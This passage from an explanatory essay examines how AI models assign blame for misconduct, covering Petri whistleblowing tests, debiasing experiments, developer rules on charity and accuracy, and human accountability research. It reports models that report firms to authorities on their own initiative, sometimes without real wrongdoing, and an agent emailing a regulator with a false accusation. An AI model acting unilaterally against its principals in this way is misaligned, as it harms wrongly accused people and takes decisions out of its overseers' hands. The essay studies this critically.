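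Anthropic then removed one feature of the scenario at a time. In the original version, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for whistleblowing, at about 0.8, and GPT-5 lowest, at about 0.25. These scores are average grades from the judging model, not percentages of runs. Removing the permission to act independently generally reduced the scores most, to below 0.05 for GPT-5. Removing the leaders' involvement or the wrongdoing itself reduced them less.

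Permission can reasonably matter, since a model without it may suspect fraud and properly leave the response to others. A score that depends less on whether anyone did anything wrong is much harder to defend. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following narrative patterns. A secret memo and complicit bosses resemble the start of a story about a scandal, and a model trained on many such stories may supply the usual ending.

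A model that reports a firm for putting sugar in sweets makes its mistake at the first step of Malle's path model, which is detecting whether an event broke a norm. This is not dispositional bias, because the report doesn't explain anyone's behaviour by character. The tests show that some models could accuse people without good grounds, but they didn't measure how the models assessed the people they accused.

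They are also a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real firm. *Audit tools of the trade* notes that Petri's original purpose was to find harmful behaviour, not to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make the scenarios more realistic, partly by placing the suspicious material later and surrounding it with ordinary content. Several models then took less initiative, apparently because some of them missed or ignored the material. Part of the earlier behaviour therefore probably depended on how conspicuous the evidence was.

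The new version also includes scenarios in which a model receives private information that could clear someone. These would be the most useful for studying excuses, but the published averages combine all 181 scenarios.

### What the files leave out

Anthropic warns that current systems often see limited or skewed information and misunderstand some of it. The warehouse case shows how skewed records can mislead even an agent that reads them correctly. The worker's false entry is in the maintenance log and the injury is in the accident report, but neither includes the threat, because the manager made it aloud.

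Suppose 1,000 workers face such a threat and another 1,000 don't, and the two groups falsify logs at the rates used earlier. Suppose also that one threat in five leaves a trace in the files, such as a text message.

| Workers who falsified the log | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Threat with no trace | 72 | 360 | 432 |
| Threat with a trace | 18 | 90 | 108 |

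An agent that finds no threat in the files and concludes that there was none will put the probability of dishonesty at 60/105, or 57%. But the files look the same for all 537 workers in the first two rows, and 132 of them are dishonest, so the correct probability is 25%. The agent's figure would be right only if every threat left a trace in the files. To judge the worker fairly, the agent needs to know roughly what its records usually omit, which it can't learn from the records alone.

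The same reasoning can work against the accused. If managers in this firm always sent instructions in writing, the absence of a threatening message would be good evidence that nobody had threatened him.

An agent that emailed its conclusion to a safety regulator would pass the error on. The regulator would see a signed false entry, a broken leg and perhaps the word "falsified", but nothing about the threat. The firm couldn't withdraw the email, and the regulator might keep it even after clearing the worker. He might first learn of the accusation from an investigator, and by then his manager would have had time to delete any message that supported him.

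*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that reporting by machines needs an institutional procedure, including verification and protection against false reports and deliberate manipulation. Without protection against manipulation, anyone who can add a document to the files could use the agent to accuse a rival. Verification would give the worker a chance to mention the manager's threat, if whoever checks the report does not answer to that manager.

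## Attempts to reduce the bias

The manager's threat isn't in the warehouse case files, so an agent that relies on them can't correct its mistake by reasoning better. A model that has read about the threat and ignored it needs a different remedy. Researchers have tried adding information to prompts, and they have also trained models to argue against their first verdict. Developers have written rules about how charitable a model should be. The two trials on models used disaster messages and failed computer tasks, so they offer only indirect evidence about misconduct.

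### Adding a goal or a context

*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026) tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on classifying tweets posted during disasters. In one task the models had to identify the writer's intent, such as seeking or offering help, and in the other the tweet's theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering.

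One tweet gave a link for anyone whose horses needed shelter from a wildfire. When told only to think step by step, Llama 3 classified it as a request for help. The researchers' method has the model state the writer's goal before it reasons about the classification. Llama 3 wrote that the person wanted to connect horse owners with a source of shelter. The researchers included this sentence as a hint in the next prompt, and the model then correctly classified the tweet as an offer of help. When the task was to identify a tweet's theme, the hint was a summary of the tweet, which the researchers used to represent its context.

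The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100 on the English tweets, without and with the hint.

| Tweets and task | Hint | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lilac wildfire, intent | Goal | 80.8, 88.7 | 77.6, 81.8 |
| Thomas wildfire, intent | Goal | 82.5, 86.2 | 79.4, 87.4 |
| Alberta floods, theme | Summary | 74.0, 79.3 | 81.0, 82.8 |
| Colorado floods, theme | Summary | 79.4, 83.2 | 83.6, 84.8 |

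Gemma improved on the English tweets too. In Spanish, Italian and Haitian Creole, the method did best in 8 of 12 comparisons. Simply telling a model to remove bias from its answer was unreliable and lowered Mistral's score on all four English sets.

These gains in classification are real, but they are weak evidence about attribution. Salemi and colleagues define attribution bias as relying unevenly on personal and situational causes when a task calls for one or the other. They measure it only through classification scores, so if a hint about the goal helps, they conclude that the model had been neglecting goals. But "wants to connect horse owners with shelter" is almost a paraphrase of "offering help", so the hint may have largely given the model the answer. The extra step also gave the model more text to work with, and the researchers didn't test an irrelevant hint of similar length.

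If their interpretation is right, the models gave the person too little weight. The researchers also asked each model 200 times which kind of cause matters more for detecting intent, and all three underrated personal causes. The usual worry about dispositional bias is that models overrate them. A goal is a reason in Malle's sense, not a character trait, so a model could give goals more weight without judging anyone more harshly.

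The hints contained only information that was already in the tweet or the model. Human checkers found 98% of a sample faithful to the tweets, which is reassuring when the tweet contains everything the model needs. But the warehouse log doesn't mention the threat, so a model asked to describe the context of the false entry would have to leave the threat out or invent one, and an invented threat would be worse than no context. The firm would have to get the missing fact from the worker, the manager or their messages. Models may well use such a fact once they have it, as they did in the kidney study when the patient couldn't have known the risk.

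### Arguing against the first verdict

Asking models to review their answers doesn't necessarily help. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, it made the models' rankings worse. Li and colleagues instead trained a model called ReTAS to challenge its first explanation in three fixed steps. It states that explanation (the thesis), tests the opposing explanation against the evidence (the antithesis), and then decides on a cause and a corrective action (the synthesis).

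They used the financial and database tasks described earlier, in which each failure has a known cause, either the search or the agent's own reasoning. For each question, GPT-5.1 wrote two worked examples. One began as a defensive agent blaming the search and the other as a critical reviewer blaming the agent, but both had to reach the same, correct cause. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on these examples, and then had it practise by making eight attempts at each case and learning from their relative scores. The score was

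R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃

where R₁ rewards following the format, R₂ naming the correct cause, and R₃ answering the original question correctly. If each part is worth 1 when satisfied, an attempt with the right format and answer but the wrong cause earns 5 of the 7 points.

The next table shows how much each stage contributed. "Asymmetry" is the percentage of cases in which the model blamed outside causes when cast as the agent but blamed the agent when cast as the reviewer.

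| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cause, finance | Correct cause, databases | Asymmetry, finance | Asymmetry, databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one view | 51.2% | 33.0% | – | – |
| Untrained, both roles | 50.0% | 35.4% | 22.7% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 45.8% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Trained on worked examples only | 67.7% | 61.2% | 12.4% | 10.6% |
| Full training (ReTAS) | 71.2% | 61.4% | 5.4% | 10.2% |
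| Full training without R₂ | 65.5% | 56.3% | 16.8% | 27.2% |

Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. The practice stage helped on the financial questions but added almost nothing on databases. Without the reward for naming the correct cause, practice left the model worse at attribution than the worked examples alone had. Rewarding a model for completing the task therefore doesn't teach it to explain failures fairly, and in this experiment it seems to have undone some of what the model had learned.

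ReTAS still changed its verdict with its role in 12.4% of financial cases and 21.9% of database cases. Subtracting the asymmetry figures leaves 7.0 and 11.7 percentage points where the bias was reversed, with the model blaming itself when it was the agent and excusing the agent when it was the reviewer. The training therefore removed the overall tilt but left a good deal of inconsistency. Errors that balance out across cases are of little help to someone whose own verdict depends on the model's role.

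Adding an opposing reviewer without a way to reconcile the two views had mixed results. It slightly lowered GLM-4.6's accuracy about causes, from 43.7% to 43.1% on finance and from 35.1% to 34.2% on databases, though the model's answers to the questions improved. Two larger Qwen models became more accurate about causes. The clearest harm was in a simulated negotiation, where a seller earned $157 in total without any reflection, $135 with an opposing reviewer and $168 with the three steps. Li and colleagues suggest that the unresolved disagreement made the seller indecisive. They also warn that forcing a model to take the opposite view can lead to groundless self-blame. A firm that adds a "defence" agent to its "prosecution" agent may therefore not get more accurate findings.

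The work above concerns faults in AI tasks. A developer could apply the same three steps to human misconduct, but would have trouble supplying the reward, because a program can check whether a search found the right document but not why a man signed a false entry. One possible substitute is an experiment in which researchers put randomly chosen participants under pressure and count who cheats. The results wouldn't reveal any individual's motive, but they would show how much the pressure should change a judge's estimate, and the developer could reward a model for changing its own estimate by that amount.

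### Charity and accuracy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) instructs the company's models to assume good intentions and not judge the user when a request is ambiguous but has a reasonable, acceptable interpretation. For example, if someone types "legal insider trading", the model should explain how company insiders can lawfully trade their own firm's shares rather than lecture the user about crime.

That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but don't mention a change to this rule. The August update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could matter if a manager asks why "a dishonest worker" signed the log.

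Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives similar guidance about users. It says Claude, the company's model, should avoid assuming bad intent unnecessarily or moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Claude should also give businesses the benefit of the doubt when their instructions seem odd, though less of it as the potential harm grows. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, for instance, Claude should assume a plausible business reason, such as not wanting customers to take Claude's remarks as advice about delays. In effect, Claude should look for a circumstance that would explain strange behaviour, but this guidance covers the people who give Claude instructions, not the people described in their files.

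This kind of charity applies to what a person wants from the model. If the warehouse manager asks for help with a dismissal letter, the model can assume she has a legitimate reason without accepting that the worker is dishonest. But if the worker asks whether he did wrong, believing his account means believing that the manager threatened him. A model that always believes the user will therefore sometimes accuse the person who is absent, and in the paired Reddit stories, models readily accepted both sides of a quarrel.

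The rules relevant to third parties concern accuracy. OpenAI lists inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the risks its models pose, and recommends expressing uncertainty. By default, its models also shouldn't deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A model would break that rule if its summary included the false entry but knowingly left out the threat. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, and doesn't want it to help anyone make defamatory claims about real people. It also asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards people in a conversation who aren't its users, such as the other party in a negotiation. These rules are sensible, but they don't specify how much a threat should count against a signature.

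OpenAI also tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. An agent that followed this rule wouldn't email the safety regulator about the worker. The rule would limit the harm from a mistaken judgement but wouldn't improve the judgement, and it would also stop the agent from reporting a manager who really was endangering people.

OpenAI writes that its production models don't yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. Anthropic uses the constitution in training but writes that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. The documents are good evidence of what the developers intend. To find out whether the rules change how models explain misconduct, a researcher would have to compare models trained with and without them on the same cases.

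### People who must justify a judgement

A person usually has formal authority over the final decision when a model makes a recommendation. Whether that person catches errors may depend on when they learn they will have to defend their decision.

In 1985, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the effect of accountability with a version of the assigned-essay experiment. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action and learned whether its writer had chosen the side or been assigned it. Some also learned that they would have to justify their impressions of the writer. Those who learned this before reading took considerably more account of the fact that a side had been assigned, while those who learned it only after reading inferred the writer's attitude from the assigned essay, much like participants who didn't have to justify anything.

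Tetlock concluded that accountability had changed how people first took in the information. If so, asking a supervisor to sign off on a finished report is probably too late. The firm should tell her beforehand that she will have to explain her view of the worker, and have her read the evidence before the model's explanation.

The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they don't know their audience's views, and tend to move towards those views when they do. A supervisor who reports to the manager accused of making the threat knows which explanation that manager would prefer, and may favour it as a result.

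These experiments didn't involve AI. But parole board members changed their estimates after reading one sentence from a case analyst, which suggests that reviewers may adopt a model's account of somebody's motives instead of correcting it. To test this directly, researchers could give reviewers the same warehouse file with one of two model explanations, dishonesty or the threat, or with no explanation. In some files, the evidence should contradict the explanation. If reviewers still moved towards the model's account in those cases, their approval would do little to protect the worker.

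Accountability may work on human supervisors because they worry about losing their reputation or job over a bad decision. A model has neither to lose, so researchers would need to test separately whether telling it that it will have to justify its answer reduces the bias.

### Counting wrongful blame and wrongful excuses

A remedy can also go too far. A model that excuses every worker who falsifies a log never blames anyone unfairly, but it also denies that anyone did wrong when a colleague ends up with a broken leg. Excusing a worker who falsifies logs every week also leaves that worker free to injure someone else. Prompts asking models to answer as a person from China showed that it is easy to move answers towards circumstances, but doing so is an improvement only in cases that warrant it.

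Suppose a tester has 200 cases. In 100 the accused has a valid excuse, and in the other 100 there is none. All the figures in this example are invented. The last column is

discrimination = share excused with a valid excuse − share excused without one

| Model | Wrongly blamed, out of 100 with a valid excuse | Wrongly excused, out of 100 without one | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 40 | 10 | 60 − 10 = 50 points |
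| Told to look for an excuse | 5 | 60 | 95 − 60 = 35 points |
| Given checked evidence of the circumstances | 20 | 12 | 80 − 12 = 68 points |
| Excuses everybody | 0 | 100 | 100 − 100 = 0 points |

Instructing the model to look for an excuse reduces wrongful blame from 40 cases to 5, but it also makes the model worse at telling good excuses from bad ones. Checked evidence makes the model better at this but leaves more people wrongly blamed than the instruction does. A ranking based only on wrongful blame would put a model that excuses everybody first and the instruction second.

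The number of errors also depends on how many of the accused have a valid excuse. If only 200 of 1,000 accused workers have one, the original model wrongly blames 80 workers and wrongly excuses 80, for a total of 160 errors. With the instruction, it wrongly blames 10 and wrongly excuses 480, for a total of 490. With checked evidence, it wrongly blames 40 and wrongly excuses 96, for a total of 136.

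An institution may reasonably decide that one error is worse than the other. Criminal courts, for instance, generally treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. In the 200 test cases, the instruction raises the total number of errors from 50 to 65, but if each wrongful blame counts double, the weighted total falls from 90 to 70. Because the weights can determine whether the instruction looks like an improvement, the institution should choose them before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could pick weights that favour a remedy it has already adopted.

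Many excuses are only partial, like the warehouse worker's. A tester could have a panel rate each person's blame from 0 to 10, then record separately how often the model's ratings are too high and too low, and by how much. Averaging all the errors together would hide them, since a model that was three points too harsh on half the workers and three points too lenient on the rest would have an average error of zero.
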